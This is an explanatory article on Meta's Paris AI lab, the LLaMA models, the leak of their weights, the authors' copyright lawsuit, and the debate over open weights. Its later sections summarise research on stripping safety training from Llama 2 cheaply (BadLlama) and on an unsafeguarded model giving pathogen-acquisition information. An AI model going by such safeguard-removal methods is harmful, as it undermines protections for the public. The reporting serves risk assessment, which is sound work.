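# Meta's Paris AI research lab: LLaMA, the leak of its weights and the founding of Mistral AI

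## What was Facebook's Paris AI lab, and how did it work before LLaMA?

Facebook opened an AI lab in Paris in June 2015 as a branch of its research group FAIR (Facebook AI Research, later Fundamental AI Research). Researchers there led the development of LLaMA, a language model that the company, by then called Meta, announced in February 2023. The model's weights leaked online a week later. Two of the researchers who developed LLaMA went on to co-found Mistral AI, now the best-known AI company in France.

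FAIR dates from 2013, when Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a French professor at New York University and a specialist in neural networks, to run its AI research. *Facebook to expand artificial intelligence team to Paris* (Vanian, 2015) reports that the group had about 40 members by mid-2015. They worked in Menlo Park, California, and in New York, and Paris became the third site. Facebook announced that the Paris team, like the other two, would do long-term research on images, language, speech and the computing systems behind them. The company hoped the results would eventually improve its News Feed, photos and search.

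Facebook first considered Britain for the lab, according to AFP's *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris* (2015). Its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said it chose Paris instead because of the concentration of talent in France. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, credits LeCun with persuading the company to choose Paris. Genethique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015), citing the French broadcaster BFM, mentions France's research tax credit as one of the considerations.

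The lab started with six researchers according to AFP, or five according to Genethique, and about ten more were due by the end of the year. LeCun was already promising the biggest AI research facility in continental Europe. Florent Perronnin, who had spent many years at Xerox's European research centre, ran the lab at first; XPRIZE's *Florent Perronnin* lists him as founding director. By January 2018, Antoine Bordes was running it. That month Facebook promised €10 million for AI in France and said it would double its Paris research staff to 60 (Meyer, 2018, *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive*).

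### Doctoral students on the payroll

FAIR ran much like a university department. Its researchers set their own agenda and published their findings, and many kept a part-time university post, as LeCun did at New York University. Facebook (2018) compared this arrangement to that of medical professors who also practise medicine. FAIR also released much of its code and many of its models. Its openness and the part-time posts probably helped with hiring, since academics could join without giving up publishing or teaching.

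The Paris lab's ties to public research went further. When it opened, Facebook already had an agreement with INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, for joint work by researchers, doctoral students and postdocs. Facebook also made heavy use of CIFRE, a French scheme dating from 1981 in which a company employs a doctoral student for the three years of a thesis and shares the supervision with the university where the student is enrolled. In 2018 Facebook raised its number of CIFRE places to 40. Meyer put the earlier number at 10, while the company put it at 15.

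The scheme shaped the lab more than any other policy. In *Les trajectoires des chercheurs passés par META FAIR* (2025), the consultancy Asterès traced 123 people who had worked there since 2015, 64 of whom had arrived as doctoral students. Meta paid for the study, which makes its praise of the lab's influence less reliable, but a headcount taken from LinkedIn profiles is harder to bias. The study also found that doctoral students left Meta far more often than staff did. Of the 42 who had finished their theses, 26 worked outside Meta by 2025, compared with 9 of the 59 people who had joined as researchers or engineers.

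Hugo Touvron, LLaMA's first author, and Guillaume Lample, its last author and later a founder of Mistral, both took their doctorates through the company's programme. Thomas Scialom, who led the work on LLaMA's successor at Meta, confirmed this in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*. Touvron wrote a prize-winning thesis at Sorbonne University on designing and training networks that interpret images. The university's *ISIS-GRETSI-EEA 2023 thesis prize* (2023) names Hervé Jégou, a FAIR researcher, and Sorbonne's Matthieu Cord as his supervisors.

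Timothée Lacroix, another LLaMA author and Mistral founder, also went from doctoral student to researcher at FAIR Paris, though the evidence for this is less direct. Asterès found that two of Mistral's three founders had been doctoral students and then researchers there. The third, Arthur Mensch, came from Google DeepMind, so the two must be Lample and Lacroix. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Lacroix's 2020 thesis at the University of Paris-Est, on methods for filling in missing facts in databases.

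### What the lab published

Faiss, one of the lab's early products, is a software library for similarity search that is still widely used. A program first turns each picture or text into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. Faiss then searches a very large collection for the lists closest to a given one. Matthijs Douze, who works on Faiss, joined the Paris lab in November 2015 after ten years at INRIA in Grenoble, according to his staff page at Facebook. By 2025 Faiss had more than 34,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Asterès names the database company Zilliz among the firms that built their products on it or borrowed from it.

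Lample's doctoral work was on translation. Translation systems at the time learned from parallel texts, which contain the same sentences in two languages, but few such texts exist for most pairs of languages. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) tried to do without them. They trained a model on separate collections of text in each language. It learned to convert sentences from both languages into points in a shared mathematical space, and to rebuild sentences in either language from those points. It could therefore translate an English sentence into French without training on any translated pairs.

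Researchers usually measure translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output overlaps with a human translation. The 2017 model scored 32.8 on Multi30k, a collection of short image captions, but only 15.1 on a harder English-French test. Within a few months, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, reached 28.1 on English-French and 25.2 on German-English, more than 11 points better than earlier methods of this kind. Researchers in both Paris and New York contributed to this work. Lample led both papers, and his co-author Alexis Conneau was a resident doctoral student in Paris, according to DeepAI's *Alexis Conneau*. The senior author, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, listed New York as his office in *Analyzing and Tackling Challenges in NMT* (2018).

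DINO, a method for training image models, was also designed to learn without human labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) took two copies of one network, called the student and the teacher, and fed them different crops of the same picture. Training pushed the student's output towards the teacher's, while the teacher's weights were set to a running average of the student's recent weights. Networks trained this way can easily collapse into giving the same output for every picture, but two small adjustments to the teacher's output were enough to prevent this.

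DINO networks learned to pick out the outlines of objects without being trained to, and these outlines did not show up as clearly in networks trained with labels. On ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a photograph shows, a simple classifier on top of the best DINO network reached 80.1%. Labels still had an edge at equal size, with one small network scoring 79.8% when trained with them and 77.0% with DINO. Mathilde Caron, the lead author, divided her time between FAIR and INRIA, so the paper is a fair example of what the 2015 agreement was for. Caron and colleagues put the code and the trained models online. According to Asterès, users downloaded a later version, DINOv2, more than nine million times in about a month in early 2025.

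Much of the team that later built LLaMA first worked together on mathematics. In 2022 Lample, Lacroix and six others published HyperTree Proof Search, a system that uses a neural network to search for proofs of theorems. Six of the eight authors dblp lists (Lample, Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Thibaut Lavril, Xavier Martinet and Aurélien Rodriguez) later co-wrote the LLaMA paper.

### Language models, and what it means to open one

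A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; some models also treat each digit of a number as a separate token. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve the predictions. Running the finished model is called inference. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model, train it further or remove any restraints the developer built in, and the developer has no practical way to get the file back.

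A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text and follows instructions poorly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that its base model, when given an instruction, tended to write a dialogue beginning with that instruction instead of carrying it out. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are base models that have been trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

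Developers can share a model to different degrees. Many keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text and get text back. In a gated release, the developer sends the weights to applicants it approves. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, whatever the licence allows. Open source is a stricter standard, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. People often confuse open weights with open source, and companies have reason to blur the two. Asterès, for example, counts LLaMA among FAIR's open-source work, although LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use.

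### OPT-175B and Galactica

Meta released two large language models in 2022. The first, in May, was OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues built it to match OpenAI's GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's servers. They argued that researchers could not study the bias and toxicity of such models without access to the weights. OPT-175B was not a Paris project. Zhang and colleagues thanked Bordes and his colleague Armand Joulin for their support inside Meta, but neither is an author.

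OPT-175B roughly equalled GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard tests and fell behind on three. Zhang and colleagues were unusually frank about the difficulty of training the model and about its faults. They published a logbook of the training, which ran on 992 Nvidia A100 chips and needed at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of failing hardware. The model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, probably because so much of its training data came from unmoderated discussions on Reddit. They had left this uncorrected because they wanted to replicate GPT-3. They called the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

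Meta based the terms of release on that judgement. Anyone could download the smaller versions, up to 66 billion parameters. The full model required an application and a non-commercial licence, and Meta accepted researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. Meta later released LLaMA under much the same terms, but trained it on much more text. OPT-175B was trained on a collection of about 180 billion tokens, roughly one per parameter, and Zhang and colleagues noted recent evidence that models of this type had been trained on too little text for their size. LLaMA's designers built on that evidence.

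The second model, Galactica, came out in November and was meant for scientists. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, trained it on 106 billion tokens, most of them from 48 million scientific papers. They selected the texts carefully and trained on them several times, while other developers made a single pass over a vast crawl of the web. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters, solved 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, while Google's PaLM, more than four times as large, solved 8.8%. It also recalled 68.2% of equations correctly, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. Taylor and colleagues presented Galactica as a new way to access scientific knowledge, able to write encyclopedia articles and literature reviews, and used it to help draft their own abstract.

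Meta put a public demonstration of Galactica online on 15 November 2022 and took it down three days later, after users got it to write racist and false text in the style of a scientific article. Taylor and colleagues had already acknowledged that a model that stores facts in its weights may blend them together, a fault known as hallucination. Galactica was also a base model. It had learned what a scientific paper looks like, and it presented true and false statements in the same form, with references.

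It is hard to judge how far the episode changed Meta's policy, because the best inside account is one man's recollection. Scialom, who had worked on Galactica, told Latent Space that ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Galactica's release and that Meta's leadership then wanted something like it as soon as possible. Meta was therefore under pressure to release models as well as to hold them back. Scialom also described a successor to Galactica that followed instructions and worked inside Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, where it could find a citation and insert it on request. He had tested it and thought it worked very well, but Meta never opened it to the public, which he put down to the backlash. Meanwhile, colleagues in the Paris office were building LLaMA.

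## How was LLaMA built, and what did it show?

The Paris team's model was first called Genesis. In late January 2023, Mark Zuckerberg wanted to release an AI project quickly, despite worries inside the company about regulators. According to The New York Times (2023), the Paris researchers had Genesis ready, and Meta renamed it LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four base models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, known as LLaMA-7B, 13B and so on. The paper lists all 14 authors under "Meta AI", without a city, but there is good evidence that three of them worked in Paris. Scialom told Latent Space that his friends in the Paris office created LLaMA, and named Touvron and Lample. Lacroix was also a researcher at FAIR Paris.

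Four more probably worked there too. Marie-Anne Lachaux, Thibaut Lavril and Baptiste Rozière later joined Mistral, and Edouard Grave went to Kyutai, another Paris lab, according to Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*. Xavier Martinet and Aurélien Rodriguez had worked with Lample on HyperTree Proof Search, which is weaker evidence that they were in Paris. It is less certain where Faisal Azhar, Naman Goyal, Eric Hambro, Gautier Izacard and Armand Joulin worked. LLaMA can fairly be called a Paris-led project, but its 14 authors may not all have worked in Paris.

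### Smaller models, trained for longer

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power for training can use it on a larger model or on more text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the best split is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 200 billion tokens. Researchers call this split compute-optimal.

Touvron and colleagues objected that this rule counts only the cost of training. A developer trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it, and inference costs more for a larger model. If many people are going to use the model, training a smaller one well past the compute-optimal point can be cheaper overall. This works only if the small model keeps improving, and their 7B model was still getting better after a trillion tokens.

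Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. LLaMA-7B has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.0 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.0 × 10²² operations. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation would train a better model, with about 18 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens of text. But inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 18B model would take about 2.7 times as much computation to run, and its weights would take up 2.7 times as much memory.

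The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute-optimal size for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 18 billion |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 25 billion |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 48 billion |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 68 billion |

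The largest model is therefore close to compute-optimal, and only the smaller ones really put the paper's idea into practice. Scialom told Latent Space that the LLaMA team could have got better scores for their paper, but preferred to make the models that would be most useful to other people. He calls putting scores first the "Chinchilla trap". His account fits the 7B and 13B models well, but it hardly fits the 65B model.

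### Data, design and training

The smaller models needed 1.4 trillion tokens of text, nearly eight times as much as Meta had used for its earlier OPT-175B. Touvron and colleagues used only data anyone could download, so that they could release the models openly. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English pages the team filtered themselves made up 67% of the mixture, and C4, an existing cleaned-up collection from the same archive, made up another 15%. The rest was computer code from GitHub (4.5%), Wikipedia in 20 languages (4.5%), books (4.5%), scientific papers (2.5%) and questions and answers from Stack Exchange (2%).

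The team filtered the web pages by removing duplicate lines, non-English pages and text that looked badly written. They also trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, and discarded pages that did not resemble references. They trained the models on most of the text once, but on Wikipedia and the books about twice.

The design was conventional. LLaMA is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7B model and 80 in the 65B. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. Touvron and colleagues made three main changes to the original transformer of 2017, all of which they took from earlier work:

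- RMSNorm rescales the numbers going into each part of a layer to a standard overall size, which keeps training stable.
- SwiGLU replaces a simple rule, which turned negative numbers into zero, with one in which some numbers control how much of the others gets through.
- Rotary embeddings mark a token's position by rotating its numbers through an angle that depends on that position, so that a comparison of two tokens reflects how far apart they are.

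The team put much of its engineering work into making training faster. It rewrote code to save intermediate results that were slow to recompute, and had the chips calculate while they exchanged data. The 65B model was trained on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, about twice as many as OPT-175B. Each chip processed around 380 tokens per second, or about 780,000 together, a rate at which 1.4 trillion tokens take 21 days.

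Those 21 days were a small part of the work. Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used the chips for about five months and consumed 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the final runs of the four models account for only 777. The rest presumably went to experiments and failed attempts. Buteau, who has summarized Lample's interviews, reports that months of tests on data, model size and code came before the final run. In one large run, the model's errors started rising after about two weeks because of a number format that had looked safe in small tests.

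### How good was it?

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of its parameters, and this result drew the most attention. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. LLaMA-13B was also ahead on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both had scores. It could run on a single V100, a chip already several years old, so a university group could use it without a large cluster.

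This comparison somewhat overstates LLaMA's advantage. GPT-3 dated from 2020 and, as Scialom pointed out, was far too large for the amount of text OpenAI trained it on. A well-designed model of that size would have been much harder to beat. Touvron and colleagues also took the rival models' scores from other papers, where the questions may have been posed differently, so a gap of a point or two means little.

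LLaMA-65B's stronger competitors were DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. It scored higher than Chinchilla on all five common-sense tests with results for both models, and higher than PaLM on five of seven. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 73.0% to Chinchilla's 64.6% when each model was first shown 64 examples. On MMLU it scored lower than both, with 63.4% to Chinchilla's 67.5% and PaLM's 69.3%.

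LLaMA was weak at mathematics. LLaMA-65B solved 10.6% of the problems in MATH, a little more than PaLM but only about half as many as Galactica. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, it scored slightly below Minerva-62B, a Google model with extra training in mathematics, when each model had one attempt per problem. It scored higher than Minerva-62B, 69.7% to 68.5%, when each model answered every problem 100 times and the most common answer counted. Touvron and colleagues wrote that LLaMA-65B outperformed Minerva-62B on GSM8k, which is true only under the second method.

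These scores were all for base models. In a single experiment, the team briefly trained the 65B model to follow instructions, and its MMLU score rose to 68.9%. That was higher than any other instruction-trained model of moderate size in their comparison, but far below the 77.4% of OpenAI's best model at the time. The result was an early sign of how much anyone with the weights could improve the model with a little extra training.

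Newer models have long since surpassed all of these scores. According to *LLaMa* (Matuschak, 2024), Meta's own Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had reached 88.6% on MMLU by July 2024. The small models improved even more. The 8B version of Llama 3.1 scored 72.6% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 23.7% for LLaMA-65B.

Training small models for longer also became normal practice, and developers took it much further than the Paris team had. Meta trained the 8B version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, and the model was still improving. Small models also improved with help from larger ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, Joe Spisak of Meta described the 405B model as a "massive teacher" that Meta used to improve the smaller ones. A company that wants the best small model may therefore have to pay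 for a very large one first.

### Books3 and the authors' lawsuit

Touvron and colleagues suggested that LLaMA-65B did poorly on MMLU because it was trained on too few books. Its training data included 177 gigabytes of books and scientific papers, while rival models were trained on up to two terabytes of books. LLaMA's books caused Meta more legal trouble than anything else in the training data.

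The books in LLaMA's training data came from two collections. Project Gutenberg contains books that are out of copyright. Books3, part of a public dataset called The Pile, includes many still in copyright, among them Junot Díaz's *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao* and Sarah Silverman's memoir *The Bedwetter*. Books3 was "publicly available" in the sense that anyone could download it, but the authors had not agreed to this use. In 2023 Silverman, the novelist Richard Kadrey and others sued Meta in California, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to thirteen.

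In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Meta had first tried to license books, and that its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Only one publisher named a price, and most did not own the rights Meta needed. Meanwhile, in October 2022, Meta had downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that gives away copyrighted books, to find out whether the books were worth having. In spring 2023, after the question had reached Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on them without a licence. LLaMA had already been released by then, so the dispute over that model concerns Books3, while the shadow libraries matter for its successors.

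Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on 25 June 2025 that training on the thirteen authors' books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He reasoned that Meta had copied the books for a very different purpose from the one they were written for. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but even experts trying to make it do so never got more than 50 tokens at a time. The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for AI training, but the judge held that the law did not entitle them to the market for those licences.

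Even so, Chhabria wrote that such training would probably be illegal in most cases. The argument he found most promising was that AI models could flood the market with competing books and so reduce what human authors earn. The plaintiffs, who he said "made the wrong arguments", had barely raised it and offered no evidence for it. The ruling covers only the thirteen plaintiffs, so anyone else whose books Meta used can still sue.

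The authors have not yet been able to appeal. On 8 July 2026 Chhabria told them to wait until he could send the question to the appeals court together with related cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. On 28 October he took over three more related suits by authors, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

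The remaining dispute in the original case is about how Meta downloaded the shadow libraries. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users normally upload pieces of a file to each other while downloading it. The authors suing Meta say it distributed their books this way. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta replies that uploading is part of how BitTorrent works and that fair use covers it too. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads once a download was complete, but it apparently didn't stop them during the download.

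In September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over records of the commands its staff had typed on the servers involved. In October he ordered it to name everyone who had decided to download the libraries or to use BitTorrent to do so (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026)). The authors' main brief is due on 11 December 2026 and the hearing is on 25 February 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

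### What the safety tests covered

Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA for toxic language, social bias and false statements. To measure toxicity, they had the models complete about 100,000 prompts, and an automatic service rated each completion from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The three smaller models averaged between 0.104 and 0.107, and the 65B model averaged 0.128. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful answer, the smaller models' averages fell, but the 65B model's rose to 0.141. The researchers concluded that toxicity increases with model size, although nearly all of the increase was between the 33B and 65B models.

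The first of two bias tests, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so an unbiased model would score about 50%. LLaMA-65B scored 66.6%, slightly better than GPT-3 (67.2%) and OPT-175B (69.5%). It was the least biased of the three on race and the most biased on religion, where it scored 79.0%.

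The other test, WinoGender, measures how well a model identifies whom a pronoun refers to. In one example, a nurse tells a patient that "his shift" is about to end, and the model has to identify "his" as the nurse's. LLaMA-65B was right in 72.1% of the sentences with male pronouns, but in only 63.3% of those where the pronoun referred to someone in a mostly female occupation, such as nursing. The model was evidently relying in part on stereotypes about jobs.

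LLaMA-65B answered 57% of questions truthfully on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. That was twice GPT-3's rate, but Touvron and colleagues warned that LLaMA was still likely to make things up. Meta had already faced criticism for the same fault in its earlier model Galactica.

Touvron and colleagues wrote that these tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks" of such models. The tests measured what LLaMA tended to write when nobody was trying to misuse it. The team did not test whether LLaMA could help someone commit fraud, break into a computer or make a weapon, or whether it would repeat personal information from its training data. They also did not examine how much more harmful it might become if someone trained it further for a bad purpose, which mattered because Meta was about to send its weights to thousands of people.

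## How did the weights leak, and what came of the argument over open weights?

Meta's legal and policy staff had objected when the Paris team asked to openly release Genesis, the model that became LLaMA. The staff warned that people would misuse it and that Meta would take the blame, according to The New York Times. They reminded Zuckerberg of the outcry over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms after the 2016 American election. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told him that openness could attract the attention of regulators who were already pursuing the company.

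LeCun argued for the opposite. In January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he told Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology. He had long argued that if Meta published its work, outside researchers and developers would improve it, and Meta would catch up faster. Zuckerberg replied that evening that LeCun was probably right, and settled the matter with his executives later that month.

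Meta compromised by publishing the code for running LLaMA under an open-source licence but giving the weights only to applicants it approved. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta set much the same non-commercial terms as for OPT-175B and argued that few researchers had the resources to run large models, which held back work on the models' faults. According to Goldman's *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024), LeCun blamed the restrictions on the hostile reception of Galactica.

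Meta sent the weights to about 4,000 researchers. A gated release on this scale is fragile because one careless or defiant recipient can leak the files. If each recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on, the chance that nobody would do so would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%.

### The leak

On 3 March 2023, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. LLaMA's code was already public, although The New York Times wrote that it had leaked. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not discuss where the leak came from.

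Meta began sending takedown requests on 6 March. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that the head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, published one of the requests and warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository that helped people download the weights (Meta, 2023). In it, Meta claimed copyright in the model, which it had trained partly on other people's copyrighted books. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and its copies, 403 in all.

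The notices worked on large sites that obey the law, but they could not reach copies on people's own computers. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model was now "in the worst place of all," still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who wanted it. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, worried about trust, telling The Verge that companies will be less willing to share anything if people abuse a limited release. Meta stood by its policy, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up open research.

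### LLaMA on a laptop

Biderman also expected hardware to be the main limit on what people could do with LLaMA. For the smaller models, people got around that limit within days. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary computer without a specialised AI chip. It can also store each weight less precisely, a technique called quantization. Storing the 6.7 billion weights of LLaMA-7B at four bits each instead of 16 shrinks them from 13.4 gigabytes to about 3.4, with some loss of accuracy. The software developer Simon Willison noted that by 13 March people had run the 7B model on a phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer.

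That day *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed that turning a base model into an assistant could cost less than $600. The Stanford University team trained LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Most of the money paid for an OpenAI model to write the examples. The training itself took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a preliminary evaluation, Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model.

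Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak, since Stanford researchers were the kind of applicants Meta approved. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they also withheld Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. The leak mattered more for everyone else, who could now copy the method without asking Meta for access. But even approved copies were hard to control. Alfredo Ortega, a 4chan user who said he had downloaded LLaMA-13B legitimately, turned it into a chatbot that people prompted into producing hate speech.

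### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They acknowledged that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses, and that closed ones could entrench a few large companies. But they argued that a company can respond to abuse if it keeps its model on its own servers, while a released model "will always be available to bad actors".

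The senators' examples were weaker than their argument. They complained that LLaMA would write a note from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse requests, and a fraudster could easily write such a note without it. Their criticism that Meta should have expected a leak was stronger. The LLaMA paper included no assessment of what would follow if the weights spread. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead.

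Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2. This time almost anyone could download the weights and use them commercially. Goldman describes weekly calls at which Meta's leaders debated the decision. Opponents asked how the company would charge for something it had given away, and who would be liable if someone used the model for hacking. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, favoured release. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg settled the matter by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

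The leak probably helped those who wanted open weights. LeCun told Goldman that Meta's leaders were surprised by how many people wanted the model, and that some told them it could create an entire industry. LeCun is not a neutral source, since he had wanted openness all along. But the leak had also weakened the case for caution, because anyone who wanted to misuse a Meta model could already do so, while law-abiding businesses could not use one at all.

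Meta called Llama 2 open source, but it wasn't by the usual standard. Its licence barred certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and Meta did not disclose the training data. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of "polluting" the term. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, replied that nobody owns it. The dispute matters because developers who build on Llama depend on terms that Meta writes.

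### The case for release and the case against

A researcher with the weights can look inside a model, retrain it and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Someone who can only send text to a company's server can't reliably do any of this, and the company may change the model at any time. If more people can examine a model, they should also find more of its faults. Open models also help businesses. A hospital, for example, can run one on its own machines and keep its patients' data there.

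LeCun and Zuckerberg also argued that if only a few companies have capable models, everyone else has to accept their prices and rules. "The platform that will win will be the open one," LeCun said in an article carried by the NZ Herald. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's and Google's phones. He acknowledged that generosity had little to do with the policy. Meta made its money from advertising, so giving models away did not reduce its revenue as it would OpenAI's. Meta therefore has less reason to be open once it sells access to models itself.

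The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can undo it. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block the users who exploit it, retrain the model or switch it off, but it has no control over copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote after the leak that the abilities of these models were largely unknown, so each one in wide circulation was another gamble.

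Safeguards do not solve this, because users can train them away. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher who had called the release of LLaMA "a terrible idea", helped to test this. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes how they removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, with little loss of general ability. The objection therefore gets stronger as models improve. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not oppose open models as such, but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

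Both sides can be right about their own examples. They disagree mostly about how much new harm a particular model makes possible, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

### What the evidence shows

The added harm is called marginal risk. After the leak, Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. A year later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) wrote that studies testing such predictions should compare an open model with the tools people already have and account for existing defences, such as email filters, which can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. They found that for several threats, including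 cyberattacks and biological weapons, there was too little research to determine how much risk open models added.

In a biosecurity experiment, Gopal and colleagues (2023) gave participants a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards, and the model provided some of them with nearly all the key information needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. But the experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the model added.

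In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar position. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding that open weights are safe.

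There are now documented cases of harm from open weights. Probably the clearest so far was reported in 2023 by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which found that offenders were using open image models to make sexual images of children. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3. This closely fits the critics' argument, because nobody can cut off a model that runs on a propagandist's own machines, as a company can by closing an account on its service.

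The best-known case involving Llama is less clear. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at a Chinese army academy, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them in China. Reuters could not establish how capable the tool was, and Pineau pointed out that its builders had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount. The case is therefore poor evidence that Llama gave China an ability it would otherwise have lacked. A few days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies.

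Since then developers have begun to measure marginal risk before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of other open models. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but the method is better than testing a model with its safeguards on. However, if each developer only has to show that its model is no more than slightly more dangerous than the last open one, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

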